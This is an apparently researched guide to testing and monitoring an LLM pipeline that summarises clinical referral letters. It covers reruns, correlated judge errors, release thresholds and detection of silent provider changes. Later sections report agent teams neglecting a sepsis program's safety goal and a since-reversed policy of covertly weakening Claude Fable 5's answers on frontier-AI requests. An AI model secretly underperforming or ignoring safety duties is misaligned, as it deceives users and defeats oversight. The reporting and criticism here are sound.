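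A separate part of the exercise tested two open models on cybersecurity tasks and varied one setting at a time. Doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens per attempt made almost no difference. Higher temperatures reduced one model's success rate but not the other's. Seah and colleagues suggest that other settings had already limited that model's randomness. Fixing the temperature therefore isn't enough to make two hosts comparable if their other settings differ.

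The models' results were inconsistent on one of the two sets of tasks. Across ten attempts at each task, one model had both successes and failures on 57% of the tasks, and the other did on 49%. The uncertainty in the overall success rate fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five reruns may be a reasonable starting point for the clinic, though results will probably vary less when extracting a dose than on a long cybersecurity task.

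The network has since changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, as UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains. Its first guidance recommends checking automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. The clinic should do this before letting a model grade summaries from six hosts.

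### Choosing an assigned value when no answer is certain

A summary has no single correct wording, so the clinic has to decide what to compare it with. The reference could be a panel of experts, the developer's own service or the majority of hosts.

A panel is the best choice for judging whether a summary is good enough for patients. In an example from ISO/IEC's standard, an organiser adopts an answer only if at least 80% of participants agree. The clinic could apply the same rule by asking five specialists to list the facts each summary must contain and requiring those that at least four of them list. It can then score each host on the share of required facts its summaries include and the number of false statements they make.

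Panels are slow, and experts may disagree for good reasons. Singapore AISI's *Testing AI agents for data leakage risks in realistic tasks* notes that graders can reach different verdicts because they have different opinions about a task and its context. If the specialists can't agree on a letter, the clinic may leave it out of the scores, but it should report how many letters it left out.

The developer's service is a better reference for checking whether a host runs the model correctly. It costs less than a panel and can process every letter. But a host's answer can differ from the developer's without being wrong, since Moonshot AI's service scored only 76% when compared with itself. The two answers may also match because both services misread the letter.

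Using the majority answer takes the least work, but it is also the easiest option to misuse. Suppose four of the six hosts use the same faulty version of the serving software and score 0.88, while the other two run the model properly and score 0.97. The median is 0.88, so the two good hosts get a *z* of 4.5 and look faulty. Robust averages protect against a few bad results, but not against a fault that most participants share. For a similar reason, ISO/IEC's standard allows participants' consensus for calibration work only if it traces back to accepted measurement standards.

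All six hosts could run the software perfectly and still misread a letter. They use the same weights, so if one copy misreads a smudged 3 as an 8, the others probably will too. Their agreement shows that they run the model in the same way, but it doesn't show that the dose is right. Agreement between different models is stronger evidence that it is, though different models also make some of the same errors.

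The clinic can still use disagreement to decide which letters to check. If one host returns 3 mg and five return 8 mg, someone on staff should read the scan before anyone marks the first host wrong. Staff should also read a random sample of the letters on which all six agree, because the comparison can't reveal errors the hosts share.

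## Checking each output before it is used

To decide which of today's letters to hold back, the clinic needs gates that examine each output while the pipeline is running. Blind tests and comparisons between hosts measure only how often a pipeline is wrong.

Some errors are much easier to detect than others. *A Mathematical Theory of Discursive Networks* (2025) notes that some false claims break a rule of syntax, contain an arithmetic error or contradict cited evidence, while others take about as much expertise to detect as to avoid. So it makes sense to start with the checks that need the fewest resources and save the others for whatever those can't assess. The table lists five kinds of check, from least to most resource-intensive.

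| Check | Example at the clinic | Can catch | Can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Format and rules | A program checks that each dose is within the usual range | Warfarin at 80 mg | Warfarin at 8 mg instead of 3 mg |
| Comparison with the source | A program looks for each dose in the transcription | A dose that the summary model invented | A dose that the transcription model misread |
| Repeated sampling | The extraction model processes a letter five times | A dose that changes between runs | A dose that the model misreads every time |
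| Second model | The checking model compares the summary with the transcription | A summary that lists a stopped medicine as current | A misunderstanding that both models share |
| Human reviewer | A nurse compares the summary with the scan | A plausible but wrong dose | An error on the last page, at the end of a long shift |

### Rules and source comparisons

*Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) catalogues 150 incidents in systems with at least two AI components. Of these, 97 came from the public records of 12 open-source projects and 53 from companies. In 51% of the incidents, the system kept producing wrong outputs while passing every health check. These silent failures took 4.2 days on average to notice, compared with 12 minutes for crashes. In 22% of the incidents, outputs had a valid format but the wrong meaning, so a format check would have passed them.

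In one silent failure, a company's software looked for documents relevant to a user's question by converting both the documents and the question to numbers and measuring their similarity. A scheduled job changed the conversion for documents but not for questions, and the average similarity fell from 0.78 to 0.41. The system wrote fluent answers from irrelevant documents for nine days, until a user complained.

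Paul and Nandy also built a test system with six components and introduced 23 faults, one for each type of failure in their catalogue. They ran each fault 100 times with and without each safeguard. Their output gates checked that the retrieved documents had a similarity of at least 0.62 and that the answer agreed with them. The gates caught 73% (±6 percentage points) of silent failures. A similar threshold at the company might have exposed the nine-day failure immediately.

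The 73% comes from planted faults in one test system, so it doesn't mean gates would have stopped 73% of the 150 incidents. Paul and Nandy did not test the gates in production and warn that results will vary between systems. The figure also counts only the faults the gates caught, so the clinic can't use it to predict how many correct letters a gate would hold back.

The clinic's own comparison should look for medicines that are in the summary but not the transcription, which are inventions, and medicines that are in the transcription but not the summary, which are omissions. A simple program that does this would still miss a summary that lists warfarin but leaves out that the doctor stopped it.

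### Running the same model again

If the extraction model returns 3 mg in three runs and 8 mg in two, someone should look at the scan. Rabanser and colleagues score this kind of consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if they all succeed or all fail, so five identical answers may repeat one mistake. Five runs also cost five times as much as one.

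Checking several answers to the same question adds less evidence than it seems to. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) examined a checker's errors on eight answers that a small model gave to each question. The errors had a correlation of 0.53, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always occur together. With *k* checks and an average correlation of *ρ*, the effective number of independent checks is

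*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*ρ*).

For the eight answers, this gives 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.53) = 1.7. The correlation was near zero when the checker only had to handle differences in formatting, but much higher when it had to interpret fractions or square roots.

### How often two models make the same mistake

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a second model from another company provides an independent check, using answers from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models' answers to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and Stanford's Helm had 71 models' answers to 14,042 questions. For each pair of models, the researchers counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer to questions they both got wrong.

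When both models in a pair answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm, compared with 33% expected by chance. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did accurate models from different companies. Errors were also related in a third dataset, in which 20 models rated 1,800 pairs of résumés and job descriptions.

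Models can be expected to share wrong answers more often than if they guessed at random, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. These shared mistakes are still a problem when one model checks another, because the checker can miss them. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark other models, this method overrated the models that were less accurate than the marker, because it counted a wrong answer as correct whenever the marker had given the same one.

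Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that allows for accuracy. Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

*κ* = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose two models each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right 81% of the time and would choose the same wrong option 0.3% of the time, so they would agree by chance 81.3% of the time. If they actually agree on 87% of questions, *κ* is (0.87 − 0.813) / (1 − 0.813) = 0.30. The full version of *κ* uses the probability each model gives to each option, instead of only its final answer.

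Goel and colleagues had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B rated its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B at 71% and Llama-3.1-70B at 67%, although Llama did better on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%). In a separate comparison of 130 models, more accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. The researchers note that these correlations do not establish that similarity causes the higher scores.

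Newer models have the same problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. On one set of 400 pairs, the models were 91% to 93% accurate, but they erred on the same pairs 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. With an error correlation of 0.56, the three judges are equivalent to about 1.4 independent ones.

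Larger panels don't remove the problem. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer. The models' nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right 99.99% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote of 15 models got 84.3% of questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%.

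No method of choosing between models' answers can find a correct one when every model is wrong. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 67 models 330 mathematics problems, and every model failed on the same 17 (5.2%). Any method of choosing among their answers would therefore get at least those 17 wrong.

### What shared errors do to the clinic's checker

So far, the clinic has assumed that its checking model catches 70% of the errors made by the extraction and summary models. If that figure comes from planting errors in randomly chosen letters, it may overstate how many real errors the checker catches. Real errors are probably more common in letters that confuse the summary model, and those letters may also confuse the checker.

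Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula that shows how much this matters. If two models fail on shares *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> of cases and their failures have a correlation of *ρ*, then

*P*(both fail) = *p*<sub>1</sub>*p*<sub>2</sub> + *ρ* × √(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>)) × √(*p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)).

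At the clinic, extraction and summary errors affect 489 of 10,000 letters, so *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.0489. The checker would miss an error in 30% of letters, so *p*<sub>2</sub> is 0.3. If the failures are independent, both occur on 1.47% of letters, or 147 a month. With a correlation of only 0.1, the formula gives a joint failure rate of 0.0147 + 0.1 × 0.216 × 0.458 = 0.0246, or about 245 letters, so the checker's catch rate falls from 70% to 50%. Including the 100 transcription errors that the checker can't detect, the residual error rate rises from 2.5% to 3.5%.

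A better summary model can also make the checker less effective. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Some of this drop might be because the checker and the stronger model are both Qwen models, but nearly all the checkers in the study were worse at catching stronger models' errors. The weaker models made more obvious mistakes, such as contradicting themselves. The clinic should therefore measure the checker's catch rate again if it upgrades its summary model.

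Adding more checks of the same kind helps less than multiplying their miss rates would suggest. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (Han, 2026) calculates an example in which half the answers are correct before checking and each check catches 70% of errors. After five independent checks, only 0.2% of the accepted answers would be wrong. If the verdicts have a correlation of 0.3, the figure would be 4.7%, because the checks tend to miss the same errors. The result is theoretical and assumes that the checks never reject a correct answer.

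Han recommends checkers that differ in model family, type of input or source of evidence. The evidence on model families is mixed. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested 37 models in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* and found that checking helped most when the checker came from a different family, and least when a model checked its own work. But when Gorbett and colleagues had pairs of models judge the same statements, pairing different families had little effect on shared errors. With one method of reading the models' internal activity, 9.8% of false statements were accepted by both models in same-family pairs, compared with 8.9% in different-family pairs. With another method, the figures were 8.4% for same-family pairs and 8.9% for different-family pairs.

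The clinic should therefore avoid using the summary model to check its own output, and choose among the alternatives by their measured catch rates. Checking against a different source of evidence, such as the scan, is likely to help more than using a different brand of model.

### Measuring the overlap on real letters

The clinic can measure shared errors by comparing how well the checker does on real and planted mistakes.

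1. Find 100 wrong summaries that the pipeline produced on its own and that a checker could recognise from the transcription. At the clinic's estimated error rate, staff would have to read about 2,000 letters, some of which they may already have read for blind tests.
2. Plant 100 errors of the same kinds in correct summaries of randomly chosen letters.
3. Run the checker on both sets, mixed with correct summaries, and compare its catch rates.

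If the checker caught 70 planted errors but only 50 real ones, a gap that large would occur by chance in fewer than 1 in 100 comparisons. The clinic should then use 50% in its error budget, because that is the better estimate of how the checker performs in practice, even if the planted errors were just more obvious.

Gorbett and colleagues also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The clinic would ask two models separately whether each of two opposite statements about a letter is true, such as "the warfarin dose is above 5 mg" and "the warfarin dose is 5 mg or less". A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If both models accept both statements in the same 6 of 100 pairs, they share errors on at least 6% of the pairs. The true figure could be much higher, because the test misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the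 true one, since those answers are as consistent as correct ones.

### Setting a release threshold

Most checks can produce a score instead of a yes or no, such as the checking model's confidence or the share of repeated runs that agree. The clinic then has to decide how high a score must be to release a letter without review. Rabanser and colleagues measure how useful a score is by pairing every success with every failure and calculating the share of pairs in which the success has the higher score. If that share is half or less, the score is useless for choosing letters to review.

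Conformal risk control is a statistical method for setting such a threshold from cases with known answers, called calibration cases. It limits the expected rate of a chosen kind of failure. Here, the failure is a letter that is both wrong and released without review. If *k* of *n* calibration letters fail in this way, the clinic can use the threshold as long as

(*k* + 1) / (*n* + 1) ≤ the chosen limit.

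The extra 1 counts the next letter, whose result is still unknown, as a failure. With 500 letters and a limit of 2%, *k* + 1 can be at most 501 × 0.02 = 10.02, so *k* can be at most 9.

To find the threshold, the clinic runs the 500 letters through the pipeline and sorts them by score, from highest to lowest. It then lowers the threshold, stopping just before it would release a 10th wrong letter. Suppose this releases 440 letters, 9 of them wrong, and holds 60 for review. At that rate, in an ordinary month the clinic would release about 8,800 letters automatically and review 1,200.

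The 2% limit applies to all letters that enter the pipeline. Only 88% are released automatically, so up to 2.3% of the released letters could be wrong on average. The limit is also an average over the sets of 500 letters the clinic might have drawn. About one set in twenty would give a threshold with a true failure rate above 3.1%.

The guarantee depends on several assumptions.

- The calibration letters and new letters must be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information about their scores or errors. A random sample of recent letters is suitable, but a set of unusually difficult test letters is not.
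- Staff must have established the correct answers reliably.
- Raising the threshold must never increase the number of failures. This holds here because a stricter threshold only holds back more letters.
- The clinic must fix its models, instructions and scoring method before it looks at the calibration results. If it tries ten scoring methods on the same 500 letters and keeps the best, the limit no longer holds.

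An unannounced model change breaks the first assumption. Suppose the summary model's provider installs a new version that makes more errors but writes just as fluently, so the checker's scores stay high. The 500 calibration letters show how scores related to errors for the old version, so they provide no guarantee for the new one. The clinic might release 4% of letters wrong while using a threshold set for 2%. A change to the checker or a shift in the letters, such as a larger handwritten share, has the same effect. After any such change, the clinic needs new calibration results, so it can rely on the guarantee only while it can tell that nothing has changed.

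A stricter error budget requires more letters. Under the 1% budget, at most 4 of the 500 letters could fail. Under the 0.1% budget for potentially harmful errors, 500 letters are not enough even if none fail, because 1/501 is about 0.2%. The clinic would need at least 999 letters with no harmful failure.

### When agents leave the checking to others

A pipeline with several checks can still let errors through if each agent leaves the problem to another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compares single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, the agents had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The instructions set a safety goal of catching at least 95% of cases and a cost goal of at most $1,000 per patient.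 No program could meet both goals, so the agents had to choose how to balance them.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 but only about 1 point for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A team's performance on a task is therefore hard to predict from a single agent's good result or from the team's good result on another task.

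The researchers used another model to read the agents' transcripts. In the sepsis task, teams were less likely to test the finished program, notice harmful results or try to fix them. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, meaning that agents kept to their assigned parts even when they saw problems that a single agent would have fixed. The explanation worked less well for the news task.

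Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems, and neither did a group chat. The most reliable remedy was for the manager to write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system, and for one agent to be responsible for meeting them, with authority to change any part of the program. The study covered only Claude models, so other models may respond differently.

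The clinic's models work in a fixed order and don't divide the job, so the result may not carry over directly. The clinic can test for a similar effect by giving its checker the same faulty summaries twice, once with a note that a nurse will review them afterwards and once without. If the checker catches fewer faults with the note, the clinic should leave the note out. Either way, the checker's instructions should make it responsible for the whole summary, and it should be able to stop a letter.

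### Delay, false alarms and tired reviewers

Automated checks add little delay. In Paul and Nandy's test system, the output gates took a median of 120 milliseconds per request. For services that must respond quickly, they suggest running the gates in the background to raise alerts, and making only high-stakes outputs wait. The clinic can make every letter wait for an automated check. Human review causes longer delays, since a letter held on Friday afternoon may stay unread until Monday. The clinic should put urgent referrals at the front of the review queue, and treat a letter as urgent if the model can't determine its urgency.

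Reviewing false alarms can cost more than running the checks. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), instructions designed to make small models catch more errors also made them reject up to 37.3% of correct proofs. If the clinic's checker rejected that share of the 9,411 correct letters it sees each month, staff would have to review about 3,500 correct letters, which would take 175 hours at three minutes each. The clinic should therefore consider the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate whenever it chooses a checker.

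Too many false alarms also make reviewers less careful. If the checker held those 3,500 correct letters for review along with 342 wrong ones, a nurse who approved every letter without reading it would be right 91% of the time, and nobody could tell from the approvals alone that the letters had not been read.

The release threshold doesn't protect against errors that reviewers miss, because it counts every held letter as safe. In the calibration example, 29 of the 500 letters might have been wrong, with 9 released and 20 held. At that rate, about 400 of the 1,200 letters held for review each month would be wrong. If reviewers missed a fifth of them, another 80 wrong letters would reach specialists, or 0.8% of all letters that month.

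People are still useful as a final check, because their mistakes may overlap less with the models' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that three models' errors on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77 with each other, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The study did not measure how often people and models make the same errors when reading letters, so the clinic should test this itself.

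The clinic can also make careful review easier. Reviewers should read the important facts from the scan before they see the summary, as the readers who settle the answers for blind tests do. The clinic can plant known errors among the held letters to measure each reviewer's catch rate, and it can limit how many letters one person reviews in a session. If the catch rate falls towards the end of a session, the sessions are too long.

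## Detecting changes by the provider and correcting past results

All of the clinic's figures, from its blind test scores to its release threshold, describe the models as they ran on the day of the test. Providers keep changing their services, sometimes by accident. The clinic has to notice such a change quickly and then find the letters that the changed service has already processed.

### Faults in the provider's machines

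In August and early September 2025, three bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure made some of Claude's answers worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) summarises the company's account.

- A routing error affected requests for Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it hit 16% of them.
- A wrong setting on one type of chip corrupted some replies from Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 over four days, and from Sonnet 4 over nine.
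- A bug in a compiler, the software that translates programs into instructions for a chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

The routing error lasted longest. Anthropic's public incident report, *Model output quality* (2025), dates it from 5 August to 4 September, with the sharpest effects after 29 August. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company's internal checks missed the problems at first and that it identified them only after many users had complained. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that its evaluations missed the faults partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and that its privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations users had not reported.

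A small daily test would also probably have missed the fault at first. If a fault affects 1% of requests, the chance that at least one of 20 test letters gets an affected reply is 1 − 0.99<sup>20</sup>, or 18%. At 16% the chance rises to 97%, but the fault stayed at that level only briefly, so the clinic should spread its test letters over the day instead of sending them all at 9 a.m.

### Changes to the product around the model

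In spring 2026 users complained again, this time about Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes in the product.

| In force | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March to 7 April | Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium | Users found the tool less intelligent |
| 26 March to 10 April | A bug deleted the model's earlier reasoning on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour | Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive |
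| 16 to 20 April | A new standing instruction asked for much shorter replies | Coding quality fell, by 3% on one evaluation |

Anthropic started investigating in early March but could not at first tell the reports from ordinary variation in feedback. Neither its own staff's use of the tool nor its evaluations reproduced the problems. The March bug got past human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test, and two unrelated experiments hid it from the engineers looking for it. The change to shorter replies had also passed several weeks of internal testing. The 3% drop appeared only in a broader set of evaluations run during the investigation.

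According to Anthropic, these changes did not affect its API, the service through which operators send requests directly to a model. A clinic that used the API would have seen no change in its summaries or its daily test results. But the changes did affect the Claude Agent SDK, a kit for building agents. If the clinic had built its pipeline with that kit but sent its test letters straight to the API, the test results would have stayed the same while the real summaries got worse. This is another reason to send test letters by the same route as real ones. Anthropic drew a similar conclusion and now wants more of its staff to use the public version of Claude Code.

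### Retired models and redirected names

When a provider retires a model, it may send requests for the old name to a newer model instead of returning an error. In September 2026, the Chinese developer DeepSeek announced that from the 14th it would route all requests for V4 Pro to its new V4.1 Flash, and charge the new model's rates, until V4.1 Pro was ready (DeepSeek, 2026). According to IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), DeepSeek first announced the redirection on 9 September, postponed it the next day to the 14th, and withdrew it on the 11th in response to users.

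V4 Pro therefore stayed available, but customers of the smaller V4 Flash got a different model. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records that the company retired V4 Flash and temporarily routed requests for it to V4.1 Flash.

DeepSeek justified the plan with tests that put V4.1 Flash ahead of V4 Pro on performance, cost and speed. The new model might well have been better at reading referral letters too, but the clinic would have had to repeat its tests and recalibrate its release threshold, and four or five days is too short for that. Anyone who missed the notice could have spotted the change from the bill, since the off-peak price per million output tokens was 13.5 yuan for V4 Pro and 4 yuan for V4.1 Flash.

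Providers intend some model names to point to different models over time. According to DeepSeek's change log, "deepseek-chat" pointed to eight successive models between December 2024 and April 2026. In October 2026, "deepseek-flash" switched to an upgraded version without a change in name or price. DeepSeek published each of these changes, so an operator could have kept up by reading the log. The clinic should assign one person to follow every provider's change log and status page, regardless of what notice the contract promises.

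### Disclosed fallback from Claude Fable 5

A fallback can change which model answers a single request. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safety classifiers, automated checks that block certain requests. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) explain in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* that the classifiers covered offensive cybersecurity, biology and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic made them cautious, so they sometimes block harmless technical work. An operator that opts in gets an answer from an older model, Opus 4.8, instead of a refusal.

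Three parts of the reply can reveal the switch.

- The "model" field names the model that finally answered.
- A content block of the type "fallback" marks the point of the switch and names both models.
- The "usage.iterations" field lists every attempt with its token counts, and labels an attempt by the second model "fallback_message".

Some replies from Opus 4.8 lack the content block that marks a switch. Once a conversation has switched, the service sends later turns straight to Opus 4.8, so those replies contain no marker. For example, if the classifiers block the third turn of a ten-turn conversation, Opus 4.8 writes the last eight replies, but only the first of those carries the marker. Software that looked only for the marker would wrongly attribute the other seven to Fable 5. A streamed reply, which arrives piece by piece, can also lack a marker if the classifiers block the request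 before the first piece. Bricken and colleagues therefore recommend "usage.iterations" as the reliable check.

The clinic has to request the fallback in each call. A retry button that builds its own request can easily leave out the fallback, and a blocked letter then comes back as a refusal. In a system with several agents, only the agent whose request the classifiers blocked switches models.

Later models follow similar rules. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says that Opus 5.5 falls back to Opus 5 on some requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, but still handles everyday medical questions such as interpreting laboratory results. The classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, so a letter's content could trigger a switch even if the clinic's instructions would not. Such letters would probably be rare, but they would differ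 systematically from the rest. If most concerned poisonings or unusual infections, the clinic's ordinary test letters would be a poor guide to how well the fallback model handles them. The clinic should test that model separately on letters of this kind.

### The limits that users could not see

At launch, Fable 5 had another restriction, which no field in the reply disclosed. When Anthropic's safeguards detected a request about developing frontier AI models, such as building the infrastructure to train them, they would make the answer less effective. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that a paragraph in the model's 319-page system card, Anthropic's safety report, described this as "not visible to the user". Anthropic estimated that it would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

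Researchers and developers objected within hours. They considered the policy dishonest because customers can't tell a deliberately weakened answer from the model's best effort. They said a tool should either do what its user asks or make clear that it won't. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology, called the policy "secret sabotage". Critics also objected to unequal access to the technology. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, pointed out that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while hindering everyone else's. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, argued that concentrating these abilities in a few hands slows science, including medical research that relies on AI.

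Anthropic had defended the restriction as a way to avoid helping those most willing to break its terms. In a later statement, quoted by Willison (2026), it said it had hidden the restriction because users can probe a visible safeguard for weaknesses, and making one robust enough to release takes time. It said it could target a hidden safeguard more narrowly and release it quickly with few false positives. This argument has some force, because fewer false positives mean less damage to innocent users, but those who are affected have no way to notice, complain or take their work elsewhere.

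Anthropic reversed the policy a day after the launch, apologised and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would instead fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would return a reason. Anthropic warned that the change might cause more false positives. The reversal addressed the complaint about honesty but not about access. Willison welcomed it but said Anthropic would do better to drop the restriction altogether. Opus 5.5 still has classifiers for a small set of requests about frontier model development, with a visible fallback to Opus 5.

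A clinic's referral letters would hardly have triggered the hidden limit, but the case shows a gap in any monitoring scheme. The expected model would still have answered under its own name, and daily test letters on other subjects would have scored normally. An operator can learn of a restriction on certain subjects only if its tests include those subjects or the provider discloses the restriction. The clinic's test set should therefore cover every specialty that receives its letters, and someone should read a new model's system card before the clinic adopts it.

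### Keeping everything else fixed

Monitoring works best when few things can change at once. If a provider offers a dated version of a model, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06", the clinic should request that version instead of using the model's general name. It should also set the reasoning effort, reply length and other options in every request, because a provider may change its defaults, as Anthropic did in Claude Code. The clinic should record every change to its own instructions, scanner and software, because a drop in quality may well start there.

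The outputs of a fixed model version can still change when the provider updates the machines and software it runs on. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) monitored 189 endpoints from ten providers for more than four months and identified 37 suspected changes. That is 0.86 per endpoint per year, so a clinic with four outside models might expect three or four a year. The rate per endpoint ranged from 2.2 a year at the hosting company Fireworks to zero across 19 OpenAI endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected open-weight models, whose customers might have expected more stability.

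No provider confirmed any of these changes. The researchers had asked four companies about earlier suspected changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of these, Nebius AI, said it makes changes regularly.

### Cheap tests that react to any change

The same study uses a very short test. The researchers send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities of the likeliest candidates for that token. These numbers fluctuate slightly from one request to the next, so the test averages them over many requests. For each of *n* candidate tokens it compares the average in one period, *a*<sub>*i*</sub>, with the average in the next, *b*<sub>*i*</sub>:

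*S* = (1/*n*) × the sum over all *i* of |*a*<sub>*i*</sub> − *b*<sub>*i*</sub>|.

Suppose three candidates averaged −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 yesterday and −0.6, −1.4 and −3.4 today. The differences are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4, so *S* is 0.2. On the real endpoints, the researchers reported a change only if *S* was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They chose such a strict rule because they had no confirmed changes to test it against.

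Running the new test hourly costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In trials on five small models, it was also much better at telling slightly altered copies from the originals, scoring 0.92 against 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its main drawback is that it needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter returned.

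A later method, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), needs only the text of the reply. It searches for prompts on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens. A tiny change to the model can make it strongly favor one of them.

1. Send many one-token prompts three times each at temperature zero, and keep those that get more than one answer. Most stable endpoints still have some, because of the rounding differences between batches.
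2. Send five of these prompts 50 times each to record how often each answer occurs.
3. Every day, send each of the five prompts three times and compare the answers with the record.

The distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between each answer's old and new shares. If a prompt used to produce "yes" and "no" equally often and now always produces "yes", the distance is (0.5 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.5. The researchers looked for endpoints whose average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least as long.

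They followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight such changes. One matched a public notice from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion. Hourly monitoring would cost an average of $0.52 per endpoint per year. However, they found suitable prompts for only about three quarters of the 131 endpoints they searched. The method also needs a low temperature, so the clinic could not use it with a model such as Claude Opus 5 that rejects changes to that setting.

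Neither test can show what changed or whether the change matters. In one of the 37 cases, the likely cause was a superficial change in how the host converted tokens to text. Both tests also cover only the start of the reply, so they could miss a host that began to cut long summaries short. Like the identity tests, they can't check how a host handles scanned images. An alarm from either test is a reason to look at results on real letters.

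### A control chart for the clinic's own letters

Laboratories check an instrument by measuring the same control sample every day and plotting the results on a control chart, a graph with limits that ordinary variation should rarely cross. The clinic can do the same with a fixed set of letters. Suppose it picks 40 letters containing 500 facts, such as doses and dates of birth, and establishes the correct value of each. It sends the letters through the extraction model every day, and a program counts how many facts the model extracts correctly. Over the first 30 days, the count averages 490, with a standard deviation of 3.

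The clinic could investigate if either of these happens:

- the count falls below 481, which is three standard deviations under the average
- the count falls below 484, two standard deviations under the average, on two days in a row.

If the counts follow a normal distribution, this rule causes a false alarm about once every 18 months. With one chart for each of four models, staff would investigate a false alarm every four or five months. If a change lowers the true average to 484, so that the error rate rises from 2% to 3.2%, the rule takes about four days on average to raise an alarm. If the average falls only to 487, the rule takes about 26 days, during which the clinic would process about 8,700 letters.

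A cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart detects small, lasting changes sooner, and Chauvin and colleagues suggest it as a possible improvement to log-probability tracking. Each day the clinic adds the shortfall from 490 to a running total and subtracts an allowance of 1.5, or half a standard deviation. If the total falls below zero, the clinic resets it to zero. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 15, or five standard deviations.

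| Day | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct facts | 488 | 486 | 489 | 485 | 487 | 486 | 488 | 486 | 487 | 485 |
| Running total | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 6 | 7.5 | 10 | 10.5 | 13 | 14.5 | 18 |

On day 1 the shortfall is 2, so the total is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. None of the ten counts is below 484, so the first rule would not have raised an alarm, but the running total passes 15 on day 10. On average, this chart detects a fall to 487 in about ten days and gives a false alarm about once in two and a half years. The clinic can use both charts, because the first reacts faster to a sudden collapse.

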